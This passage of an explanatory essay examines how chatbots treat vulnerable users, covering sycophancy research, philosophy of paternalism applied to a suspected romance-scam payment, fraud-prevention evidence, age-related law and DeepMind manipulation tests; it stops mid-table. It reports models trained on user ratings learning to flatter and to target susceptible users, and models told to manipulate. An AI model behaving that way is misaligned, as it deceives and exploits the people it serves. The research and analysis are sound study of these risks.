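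A commercial model soon showed a milder version of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Pre-launch tests had generally looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI describes a general change in behaviour, which isn't evidence that the model singled out particular users.

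Other developers have become wary of such ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how a chatbot improved while in commercial use, found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. It concluded that chatbots should not be trained directly to maximise predicted user ratings, and the developers used models that predict these ratings only to help rank possible replies.

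Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when a chatbot can't tell which users want flattery. They trained a model on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, then tested it on 1,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. The original model told 34% of the people at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Each 10-point rise in the share of validation-seekers in training added three to four percentage points to that figure.

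In signal detection terms, the model's discernment didn't decline, but its response bias shifted towards the user's side. Asking for honesty gave users little protection. The model's tendency to excuse posters who were at fault rose by 11 points when they had asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they had made no request.

When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly behaved like Williams and colleagues' chatbot. At least 96% of the time, it excused users who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault, and it judged other users who were at fault more harshly than the original model had. A chatbot that recognises susceptible users can therefore concentrate the harm of this training on them, rather than spreading it across all users as it otherwise would. However, people who want validation aren't necessarily easy to manipulate,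 and Zhang and colleagues relied on simulated users and mainly on one small model.

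## When protecting a user becomes paternalism

A system that recognises a possible victim must decide how to respond. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help wiring $9,000 to an online partner they have never met in person, who says the money is for an operation. The chatbot could tell the user that this resembles a romance scam, ask questions, delay the payment, refuse to help, or alert someone else, such as a relative or the bank. The user might be 16, 45, 78, or 78 and showing signs of confusion, such as asking twice in one conversation whether the money has gone. Philosophers disagree about which of these steps are acceptable, but none of the main positions sets an age threshold after childhood.

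### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* suggests that an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only for their own good. Telling a user about romance scams hardly meets the first condition, because it leaves them as free as before and better informed.

A refusal is harder to classify. A chatbot that declines to help send money barely limits the user's liberty if they can send it themselves in two minutes with a banking app, but an AI agent that runs the user's accounts and holds the payment back limits it a good deal. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more widely, to include interfering with someone's decision-making, so even the chatbot's refusal might count if its purpose is to change the user's mind. But a company might also refuse because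 it doesn't want to help a fraudster collect money, which isn't a paternalistic reason.

Soft paternalism permits interfering with a person's choice only to find out whether it is sufficiently informed and voluntary, or when it is not. Hard paternalism sometimes permits interfering even when the person understands and accepts the risk.

Both sides draw on an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which someone is about to cross a bridge. If an officer knows the bridge is unsafe and has no time to warn the person, he may seize him and turn him back, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If there is only a danger of harm, the officer should warn the person and let him go on, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

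A chatbot nearly always has time to warn the user and seldom knows for certain that the user's online partner is a fraudster. Mill's rule therefore allows it to inform and question a calm adult but not to delay them. His exception for people too absorbed to reflect might apply to someone in the middle of an intense online romance, but being in love can't be enough by itself, because the exception would then cover many married people too.

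The American philosopher Joel Feinberg allows more interference. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he treats voluntariness as a matter of degree and says that misinformation, excitement or clouded judgement can reduce it. In his view, the state may prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or stop them temporarily to find out whether it is. He imagines a doctor who refuses to prescribe a drug because it will harm the patient. The patient gives one of three replies, each with a counterpart in the wire-transfer case.

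In one version of Feinberg's example, the patient insists that the drug is harmless. Feinberg would let the state side with the doctor, because a patient who is wrong about the facts isn't choosing the harm. A chatbot user who says of a partner, "He isn't a scammer," may be mistaken in the same way. But the chatbot only suspects the partner, whereas the doctor knows what the drug does, so the user's reply is a better reason to check the facts than to overrule the user.

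In another case, the patient wants the drug because it is harmful. Feinberg finds this so odd that he would presume the choice is not voluntary until an objective panel is satisfied that it is. A user who knows the partner is a criminal and still wants to pay would be just as puzzling, and blackmail is one likely explanation.

The remaining patient accepts the risk for the pleasure. Feinberg calls this perhaps the most troublesome case, because the choice isn't obviously irrational. The user might say, "It may be a scam, but I can afford it, and these conversations have been worth it to me." A soft paternalist who believes this answer has to allow the payment.

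### Testing the soft paternalist argument

Applied to the wire transfer, the argument for interrupting the user runs as follows:

1. A choice made under deception is not fully the person's own.
2. Interrupting such a choice to check it respects the person.
3. Therefore a brief check is permissible.

Feinberg supports the first premise with the example of a man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, thinking it is salt. He writes that a person's nonvoluntary choices are "just as alien to him as the choices of someone else". Similarly, a user who believes they are paying for a partner's operation hasn't chosen to give $9,000 to a criminal.

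Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, thinks this is an exaggeration. A man who impetuously races his car on a foggy road may be acting entirely in character and stand by the decision even if it ends badly. Arneson also points out that a country's right to govern itself includes the right to base its policies on delusions. If personal sovereignty works the same way, it should protect a competent adult's badly reasoned choices as long as nobody coerces them. Arneson doesn't defend this view, which he calls hard antipaternalism, but he thinks Feinberg dismissed it too quickly.

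The racing driver is a good reason not to treat haste as proof that a choice isn't someone's own. He is a weaker counterexample for deception, because he knows about the fog, while the victim of a romance scam doesn't know about the fraud and would usually be horrified to learn of it. The first premise has a more serious problem, which is that the chatbot has no proof that anyone has deceived the user, and some online partners are real. The premise therefore has to cover choices that probably rest on deception, which makes it weaker support for anything beyond a check.

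Whether a check respects the person depends on how the chatbot carries it out. Feinberg says the purpose is to determine "whether the choice really is his", not whether it is wise. The chatbot could ask whether the user and the partner have spoken on video, whether the partner wants the payment kept secret, and whether the user could afford to lose the money. Some answers must lead the chatbot to help, since otherwise the check only delays a refusal.

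Honesty matters too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantian views often reject paternalism absolutely because they already forbid lying and force, its main methods. A chatbot that pretended the payment system was down to protect the user from deception would itself be deceiving the user.

The conclusion also depends on what is at stake. As Arneson explains, Feinberg came to hold that a choice must be more clearly voluntary when the harm is larger or harder to reverse. Wire transfers are hard to recover, so the chatbot can reasonably ask more about $9,000 than about $9. But even a day's delay can also do harm if the partner is real and the operation is tomorrow.

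*Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) describes a limit to this reasoning. On Feinberg's view, the state may not coerce competent people for their own good when they make a voluntary choice about their own affairs, however large the harm or slight the coercion. This allows a temporary check while it is unclear whether the choice is voluntary. Once the user has shown that they understand, it doesn't allow prolonging the check merely because the sum is large. But Feinberg's standard of voluntariness rises with the stakes, so the size of the harm still affects whether intervention is justified.

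### Agreeing to a delay in advance

In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin asks which restrictions rational people would accept as a kind of insurance against their own worst decisions. He thinks they would accept some protection against choices that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, and a waiting period for choices made under great fear or depression. A frightened user deciding how to respond to an urgent request from a partner could be making both kinds of choice.

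Sometimes a user really has agreed to the protection in advance. Dworkin gives the example of Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. A calm user could similarly tell an AI agent to wait 24 hours before sending any payment of more than $1,000 to a new recipient. When the agent later delays the $9,000 payment, it is following the user's own instruction, so the delay arguably isn't paternalism. The question is harder if the user objects at the time, because people can change their minds for good reasons.

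Dworkin sets strict conditions on restrictions without such consent. Authorities must show what harm they are preventing and how likely it is, and must choose the least restrictive alternative even when it is more expensive. Adapting a maxim of criminal law, he writes that it is "better ten men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". Taken literally, that would forbid refusing ten transfers even if nine were going to fraudsters. Delaying the transfers by a day is easier to defend because it interferes much less with the one couple whose transfer is legitimate.

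Hard paternalists weigh the same ten cases differently. Arneson argues that even an important right can give way when the interference is slight and the person's good is at enormous risk. He would therefore have grounds for stopping a user who understood the danger if the $9,000 were all they had. He also considers autonomy a major part of a good life and doesn't claim that paternalism is good policy in general.

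### The user who is 16

For children, the burden of proof can fall on those who object to interference. Dworkin argues that this is because children lack some of the capacities needed for fully rational decisions and find it hard to put off a reward. He describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later see that the restriction was wise. This gives parents authority but also limits it, because they can't justify a restriction that no child would welcome once grown. Feinberg adds that even children, after a certain age, need to make choices if they are to become responsible adults.

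The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, expresses a similar idea through the child's "evolving capacities". Under Article 5, parents' guidance should be consistent with these capacities, and Article 12 gives children's views weight according to their age and maturity. Parental authority should therefore shrink gradually rather than end on the child's eighteenth birthday. English law treats 16 as a threshold for some purposes. Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that the Act, which presumes people can make their own decisions, applies to the care and treatment of people aged 16 and over.

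Delaying the transfer or refusing to help with it is easy to justify when the user is 16. Most adults would probably be glad that something had stopped them from sending $9,000 to a stranger at that age. Few 16-year-olds have that much money, and if it comes from a parent's account, stopping the payment protects the parent and is hardly paternalistic.

Alerting a parent is harder to justify than a delay. Noticing a problem doesn't give a software company a parent's authority over a child. The teenager may be paying a blackmailer, or hiding a relationship that would get them thrown out of the house. As an adult, they might be grateful that the chatbot delayed them but never forgive it for telling their parents. The chatbot should therefore usually first ask which adult the user would be willing to tell, and override the answer only when the danger is serious.

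### The users who are 78

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires people to assume that an adult has the capacity to make a decision unless someone establishes that they lack it. An unwise decision isn't enough to establish a lack of capacity. Capacity also depends on the decision. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who can't decide a complex financial matter but can decide what to buy at the local shop.

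A 78-year-old who shows no sign of confusion should get the same response as a 45-year-old. Older victims do lose more money on average, but a user's savings are a better indication of how much they could lose than their age is.

A user's confusion doesn't show that they lack capacity, but it should change what the chatbot does. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until they have taken "all practicable steps" to help. The Act's official notes mention finding a comfortable environment or bringing in an expert to help the person express their views. For a chatbot, practicable steps might include asking one question at a time, writing a short summary of the risk, and suggesting that the user return to the decision in the morning with someone they trust. This is called supported decision-making, because other people help the person make their own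 decision.

If such help fails, the Act allows others to decide in the person's best interests, after considering less restrictive options. The committee that oversees the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to replace that standard with the best interpretation of the person's own will and preferences. In this case the two standards might lead to the same action, because a user who wants to help a sick partner presumably doesn't want to help an impostor. They would lead to different actions if the user had always given money away recklessly and enjoyed it.

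A chatbot should not decide that a user lacks mental capacity, because its method of detecting this would often be wrong. If it has to alert someone without the user's agreement, the bank is probably a better choice than a relative. The bank can speak to its customer without telling the family, and sometimes a relative is taking the user's money.

The table applies each position to the four users. Mill, Feinberg and Dworkin wrote mainly about the state, which can use force, so extending their views to a chatbot takes some interpretation.

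| Position | Aged 16 | Aged 45, or 78 without confusion | Aged 78 with signs of confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard antipaternalism | Sets no limit, since it protects only adults | Inform, ask | Inform, ask, unless the user is incompetent |
| Mill | Inform, ask, delay, refuse | Inform, ask | Also delay or refuse, if the user can't reflect |
| Feinberg | Inform, ask, delay, and refuse if the choice isn't voluntary enough | Inform, ask, delay briefly, then help if the choice is voluntary | Delay for longer, and alert someone if there is no other way to check |
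| Dworkin | Any step the user is likely to welcome later | Inform, ask, impose a waiting period, and alert someone if the user agreed beforehand | The same, with more help and more time |
| Hard paternalism | Any step that does more good than harm | Any step that does more good than harm | Any step that does more good than harm |

### Whether vulnerability belongs to the person

So far, only the 16-year-old and the user who seems confused get special treatment. But if the 45-year-old's spouse died last month, they might be the easiest of the four to deceive. Whether a chatbot should think of "the vulnerable" as a group depends on what vulnerability is.

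*Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) criticises the labelling approach, which identifies vulnerable people by traits such as age or illness. In medical research, this approach led to studies excluding children, pregnant women and the elderly in order to protect them, which left doctors with too little information about which treatments suited these groups. A chatbot that stopped helping older people with their finances would make a similar mistake, because it would deprive them of advice while removing a risk.

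In Robert Goodin's theory, which Rogers and colleagues discuss, a person is vulnerable to particular people with respect to particular threats. The user who wants to send $9,000 is vulnerable to the partner, and also to the chatbot if they rely on its advice. Goodin argues that the more one party can affect another's interests, the greater its responsibility to protect them, whether or not it caused the problem. The philosopher Eva Kittay objects that the cause matters. If she is right, a company whose companion app encouraged a lonely user to depend on it owes that user more than a company whose app only received the question.

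Rogers and colleagues worry that a duty to protect, taken alone, invites paternalism, and they want protection to strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves. They distinguish three overlapping kinds of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from being human and varies with things like age and health. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as a flood or, in this case, a bereavement. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive or unjust relationships, and sometimes from measures meant to help. Suppose the chatbot refuses to help with the payment, gives no reason, and the user complains to the partner. The partner can then say that everyone is against the two of them and explain how to pay in cryptocurrency, which leaves the user more dependent on the fraudster.

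Labels also affect how people speak. Gerontologists use the word "elderspeak" for talking to older adults in a slow, sing-song voice, with simplified sentences and endearments such as "dear". For *Elderspeak Communication*, the nursing researcher Kristine Williams and colleagues (2009) filmed staff caring for nursing home residents with dementia. Residents were more likely to resist care when staff used elderspeak than when they talked normally. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because physical care is very different from a typed warning. But a 78-year-old who feels talked down to by a warning may well stop reading before reaching the useful part.

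Treating everyone identically also has drawbacks. Arneson calls antipaternalism "an ideology of the good choosers", because people who decide well lose nothing by being left alone, while people who decide badly may lose a great deal. Rogers and colleagues similarly say that calling everyone vulnerable weakens the response to particular needs. If a 45-year-old and a confused 78-year-old are given the same dense paragraph about fraud, the 78-year-old may be unable to use it.

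Both objections are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to. People use elderspeak because of the listener's age. Repeating an answer because someone has just asked for it twice is a response to their behavior, and a tired 45-year-old can get the same help.

### Criteria for a justified adjustment

A chatbot should generally look first for warning signs in the request, such as a partner the user has never met and a demand for secrecy, which can appear at any adult age. Someone who shares Arneson's concern for people who choose badly might instead use age as the trigger for protection, if that protected enough of them. But on present evidence, age would be a poor trigger because it is a poor predictor of who is easy to mislead.

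A chatbot should go beyond giving information and asking questions only when the user risks a serious loss that is hard to reverse. Hard antipaternalists reject such intervention for competent adults, however much money is at stake. Feinberg accepts it only while the chatbot is still finding out whether the choice is voluntary.

The chatbot should choose the least restrictive step that would work. Dworkin insists on this even at considerable expense. A hard paternalist who judges only by results would abandon this rule whenever a refusal saved more people than a delay. How often they would disagree in practice depends on whether warnings and delays work.

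The check should end once the user understands the risk and still wants to pay. Hard paternalists disagree, and evidence probably can't settle the dispute, because it is about how much a person's own decision is worth when it is a bad one. A chatbot has a practical reason to side with Feinberg. It knows very little about the user's life, including what $9,000 and the relationship mean to them.

The user should also know that the chatbot is delaying the payment, and why. Kantians would insist on this disclosure, while someone who judges only by results could accept a well-meant lie. Some advocates of nudges (changes in how choices are presented that leave every option open) would also find a disclosure rule too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts even subliminal messages about healthy eating as nudges.

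Alerting someone else needs the most justification, because the user can't take back a disclosure. It requires the user's consent, given now or in advance, or strong evidence that the user can't make this decision and will suffer serious harm before anyone can help them make it. A duty to protect like Goodin's would allow an alert much sooner if nothing balanced it. For the 45-year-old and the 78-year-old who is not confused, these criteria permit a clear warning, a few questions and a short delay. If either then says they understand and want to go ahead, the chatbot should stop delaying the payment.

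## Which protective measures work, and what the rules require

Informing users is the mildest way to protect them. Trials of labels, warning letters and training suggest that this can help, although the effect is often small or fades within weeks. Payment delays, trusted contacts and restricted modes for minors are more intrusive and have much less experimental evidence behind them. Lawmakers have acted without waiting for that evidence. Most rules written specifically for chatbots protect minors, while older adults depend mainly on consumer and financial law.

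### Labels on sponsored products

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American adults who regularly read ebooks each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly chose one in five of the books on display to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

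| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% |

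The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning together, a difference that could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the experiment doesn't prove that labels are useless. The two groups also took part about three weeks apart. But more than half of the people who knew the chatbot was promoting certain books still chose one of those books.

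Some of them may have liked the book. The sponsored books were no worse than the others, so choosing one did little harm. Yet people don't seem to have learned everything they wanted to know from the labels. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and they could change their minds after the researchers explained the experiment. The share who kept the book then fell by 5 percentage points, whether or not they had seen labels.

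One reason may be that the chatbots worked partly by making the other books sound worse. They added caveats or described those books flatly, which a label on the sponsored book doesn't reveal. Changing the chatbot's instructions made a far larger difference than informing the customer. When the chatbot described every book neutrally, the sponsored share was 26.8%. A rule about what a chatbot may say for a sponsor might therefore protect people better than a label, and the company could follow it without knowing anyone's age.

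The experiment included no minors and only 129 people aged 65 and over, about 26 per row of the table, which is too few to show whether labels help older people more or less than others. It also covered only one session and a cheap product, and people may read a warning more carefully when they are about to invest their savings.

### Warning letters to past victims

DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), in *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*, measured what people did with their own money. They studied older Americans who had already paid mail fraudsters. The US Postal Inspection Service sent one group a letter to tell them that they had paid a scam, that other scammers might target them, and how to recognise the next scam. A second group received the same letter and five further mailings, two weeks apart. A control group received nothing.

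For four months, postal inspectors intercepted new payments on their way to fraudsters and recorded the return addresses. The single letter reduced the rate of repeat victimisation by 8.6%, and the series by 22.4%. These are presumably relative reductions. For example, if 20 of every 100 people in the control group had paid again, about 18 of every 100 would have done so with one letter and between 15 and 16 with the series.

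The trial is unusually direct evidence that warnings can prevent payments by older people. However, a victim who switched from posting cheques to paying by phone would count as a success. The warnings arrived over about ten weeks, so the trial covers only the first several weeks after they stopped. It included no younger victims for comparison.

### Whether training improves discernment

People who catch more scams after taking a course on them may have become more discerning or just more suspicious. Two American experiments that counted both missed scams and false alarms had different results.

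Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, tested scam-detection training on 106 younger adults (average age 20) and 108 older adults (average age 70). Some participants read a list of warning signs, such as misspellings and urgency. Others read the list and then had to click on the warning signs in three scam emails. A control group received no training. Everyone judged 24 emails beforehand and 24 new ones immediately afterwards, and half of each set were scams.

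Robb and Wendel (2021), in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, gave some American adults a training session of about four and a half minutes. These participants judged six messages and learned after each one whether it was real and which details showed this. Others read written tips, an existing official warning, or an unrelated text. In a test days later, all the groups judged 12 new messages, 7 of them fake. The percentages for this experiment are based on the average number of mistakes.

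| Group | Fake messages caught | Real messages trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Alberts and colleagues, clicking exercise, before | 70% | 59% |
| Alberts and colleagues, clicking exercise, after | 81% | 46% |
| Robb and Wendel, no scam training | 68% | 67% |
| Robb and Wendel, interactive training | 74% | 75% |

Alberts and colleagues found no improvement in people's ability to tell scams from real emails after training. The training made people more likely to call any email a scam, equally in both age groups. It also made them more confident. In an inbox with 5 scams and 95 real emails, people who had done the clicking exercise would catch about one extra scam for every two inboxes, but would mistake another 12 real emails for scams in each inbox.

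The interactive training in Robb and Wendel's experiment improved both columns, so it increased discernment. The written tips and the official warning had no reliable effect. The most likely explanation for the difference between the experiments is that half of the messages in the successful training were real. People who practise only on scams learn what is suspicious but don't practise recognising a real email that also contains a link or a deadline. The successful training also taught people a useful check, which was to open the technical details of a message's origin. In a later test with a working email program, trained people did this about twice as often as the control group.

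The benefit of training didn't extend to text messages, and it faded over time. Trained people got 1.1 more answers right than the control group after about three and a half days, but only 0.56 more after eleven and a half days. At four weeks, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment, interactive training again beat written information. The ability to spot a scam peaked at around age 49, and young adults and retirees were among the most susceptible, according to *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College.

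Reminders may help the effect of fraud education last longer. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* that short online lessons reduced susceptibility to fraud in a representative sample of American adults, and that the effect lasted at least three months after a reminder.

The evidence for older adults is thinner. Ebner and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had largely ignored the long-term effects of such training in older people. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, have since tested 144 older adults in China. Some chatted with an LLM that played a scammer, some tried to talk an LLM out of falling for a scam, and some watched a scam unfold. A control group only read about fraud. Those who faced the scammer or helped the victim became better at identifying signs of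 fraud than the control group. The helpers also did better than those who only watched, perhaps because advising someone else made them put the warning signs into words. The groups no longer differed at a follow-up.

### Training people by having them play an LLM

Lessons about scams go out of date as scams change, so some researchers teach people how AI works. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a roughly 15-minute game in which the player goes through the stages of an LLM's training. The player first predicts the next word of a text, then imitates example answers, and finally chooses which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. The game also shows how an LLM can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

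Of the 274 American adults in the experiment, 141 played the game and 133 watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money by any means, and one recommended hotels, favouring certain ones. The game cut the chatbot's odds of success by 42%.

That figure is imprecise. The chatbot that tried to get money by any means persuaded 32% of the people who had watched the video. If the reduction applied equally to all three chatbots, this one would have persuaded about 22% of the players, but the data are compatible with anything from 14% to almost 32%. The participants also knew that they wouldn't lose real money. The players met the chatbot straight after the game, so nobody knows how long the protection lasts. The researchers didn't include age in their main analysis.

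The game also made people less likely to give to the charity, so it seems to have produced general resistance, as the researchers acknowledge. Among those who paid, players gave more than the others to the charity ($72 against $62) and less to the chatbot with no honest purpose ($43 against $61). This is the one sign that players could tell a good cause from a bad one, but it is weak evidence because the averages leave out everyone who refused.

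Players rated their own knowledge of AI more highly after the game, but these ratings didn't predict who resisted, so the game didn't work in the expected way. A school or company offering such a course would need to test how participants behave, because their questionnaire scores could improve even if they were no safer.

### Payment delays and trusted contacts

Delaying a suspicious payment protects people even if they have forgotten what they were taught about scams. The evidence for this is indirect, such as the finding that people judge headlines less accurately when they are in a hurry. There seems to be no trial that randomly delays some suspicious payments and counts how many victims change their minds. A delay should help most against a caller who needs the money within the hour, and less in a romance scam, where the fraudster can use the time to reassure the victim.

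British law lets banks delay suspicious payments by customers of any age. If a bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding its customer, it can hold a domestic payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order. Before October 2024, it had to make or refuse the payment by the end of the next business day. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what information the bank needs.

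British banks must also refund most victims who were tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected that customer's ability to protect themselves from the scam. Vulnerability depends on the customer's circumstances at the time, so a 45-year-old whose spouse has just died could qualify, while a healthy 78-year-old wouldn't qualify on age alone.

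Rule 2165 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, allows but doesn't require a firm to hold a withdrawal or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting the customer. The customer must be 65 or over, or a younger adult who the firm reasonably believes has an impairment that prevents them from protecting their own interests. A 64-year-old with no such impairment therefore gets no protection from this rule, however strong the evidence of fraud is. The first hold can last up to 15 business days, and extensions can bring the total to 55.

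FINRA also requires firms to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact, an adult the firm may call if it suspects exploitation. The customer can decline to name anyone. This fits the principle that users should agree in advance to a company telling anyone else about their affairs. It is unclear whether the measure prevents losses, because it too seems to lack a randomised trial. Deng and colleagues cite research in which older people were reluctant to accept help from their families or kept information from them, and families often stepped in too late. Choosing the contact while calm might reduce the reluctance, but the firm still has to notice the problem in time.

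### Restricted modes for minors

Companies have stricter rules for minors than for adults. Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use Claude. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chats for people under 18 in November 2025. OpenAI lets teenagers use a restricted version of ChatGPT, and in December 2025 it published principles for how its models should treat them. Under these principles, the models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to seek support from people offline, and be open about what to expect from an AI. The models should neither talk down to teenagers nor treat them as adults.

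The last principle resembles the idea that protection should shrink as a child matures. OpenAI's system doesn't yet seem to work that way, since it treated 13- and 17-year-olds much the same in Common Sense Media's tests.

Those tests measure how well the restrictions operate, not whether they protect anyone. To measure protection, researchers would have to compare similar teenagers with and without the restrictions. They would also have to include what the teenagers did elsewhere, because a 15-year-old who can no longer talk to a character on one app may spend more time with friends or may move to an app with no safeguards.

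### How companion chatbots treat adults

Companies publish much less about how their chatbots treat different adults, so researchers have to infer this from conversations. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from adults' conversations with Character.AI, Replika and GPT-4.1. They sorted messages by whether the user expressed distress, asked for help or stated a belief, and replies into types such as advice, sympathy and follow-up questions. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply.

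When users described distress that came from within, GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice, Replika mostly asked questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response. Users had donated the Character.AI and Replika conversations, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a four-week study, so some of these differences may reflect who the users were and why they were chatting.

GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions as the four weeks went on. After a message about inner distress, the estimated chance of a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week. GPT-4.1 more often set limits or referred the user elsewhere instead. A simpler count of replies also showed the decline for distress with an outside cause, but not for inner distress. When distress had an outside cause, GPT-4.1 also asked fewer questions of users with more depression, anxiety and loneliness, although Chu and colleagues treat this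 comparison as exploratory.

The audit didn't test manipulation, but its results matter for protection. If a chatbot stops asking questions, a user is less likely to mention that a new online partner has begun to ask for money.

The comparison by age can't show how chatbots treat old people, because Chu and colleagues divided each chatbot's users into three equal groups. "Older" therefore meant over 36 for GPT-4.1, over 33 for Character.AI and over 41 for Replika. When GPT-4.1 users asked for help, those aged 28 to 36 were about 30 percentage points less likely to get advice than either the younger or the older group, which were treated almost the same. Differences in vulnerability wouldn't predict that pattern, and it wasn't statistically significant after the researchers' strictest correction for the number of comparisons. For Replika, there were only 10 cases in the oldest group and 9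 in the youngest. The audit therefore provides no good evidence that these chatbots adjust to age.

### What the law says about AI and age

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest ban. Article 5(1)(b), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits an AI system when all of the following are true:

1. The system exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation.
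2. Its objective or its effect is to materially distort that person's behaviour.
3. The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban protects older people as well as children. It does not require intent, so it could apply to a chatbot that learned on its own to exploit confused older users. Williams and colleagues' chatbot similarly learned to target gullible users. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

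The conditions also exclude many cases. A chatbot that steers a pensioner towards a sponsored book isn't covered, because it causes no significant harm. Loneliness or grief unrelated to age, disability or social position probably isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities, although a separate ban in the same article covers harmful manipulative or deceptive techniques used on anyone. A criminal who writes phishing emails with an LLM is already breaking the law, so another prohibition is unlikely to change much.

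California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could otherwise think it was human, and they must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also say that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The extra duties depend on what the operator knows, so they do little for a child who has passed as an adult.

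Australia's duties depend less on what a company knows. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, companion chatbot services must assess the risk of exposing children to material such as pornography or encouragement of self-harm, and the riskier services must check users' ages.

The Californian and Australian rules give a 78-year-old no more protection than a 40-year-old. New York's companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, instead requires regular reminders to users of every age that the chatbot isn't human. These would reach a confused older user without anyone having to identify them. But reminders are a form of disclosure, which changed few people's choices in the book experiment.

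The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which predates chatbots, gives older consumers additional protection against unfair sales tactics. The test is normally a tactic's likely effect on an average consumer. But if a trader could reasonably foresee that the tactic would distort the decisions only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the test becomes its likely effect on an average member of that group. The directive doesn't require significant harm, so it could cover a chatbot that pressed older customers into small purchases they would otherwise have refused.

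## What tests of AI manipulation should measure

To enforce the EU's ban on exploiting people's age, a regulator would have to find out how much a chatbot changes what people do and whether it affects some age groups more than others. Existing tests measure average effects fairly well, but few could detect a difference between age groups.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. The participants came from crowd-working sites in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each country.

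Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for instance, British and American participants divided an imaginary 1,000 pounds or dollars between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third of participants then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told one version of Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. They gave the other only the goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

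Participants then gave their opinion again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus to try a food supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the funds, supplements and charities were all invented.

The experiments measured propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) and efficacy (how often people's beliefs or actions change as a result). To measure propensity, an LLM checked Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and maligning an out-group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

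The next table gives one measure of efficacy. It shows what percentage of the participants who began on the opposite side switched, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Subject | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini with only a goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
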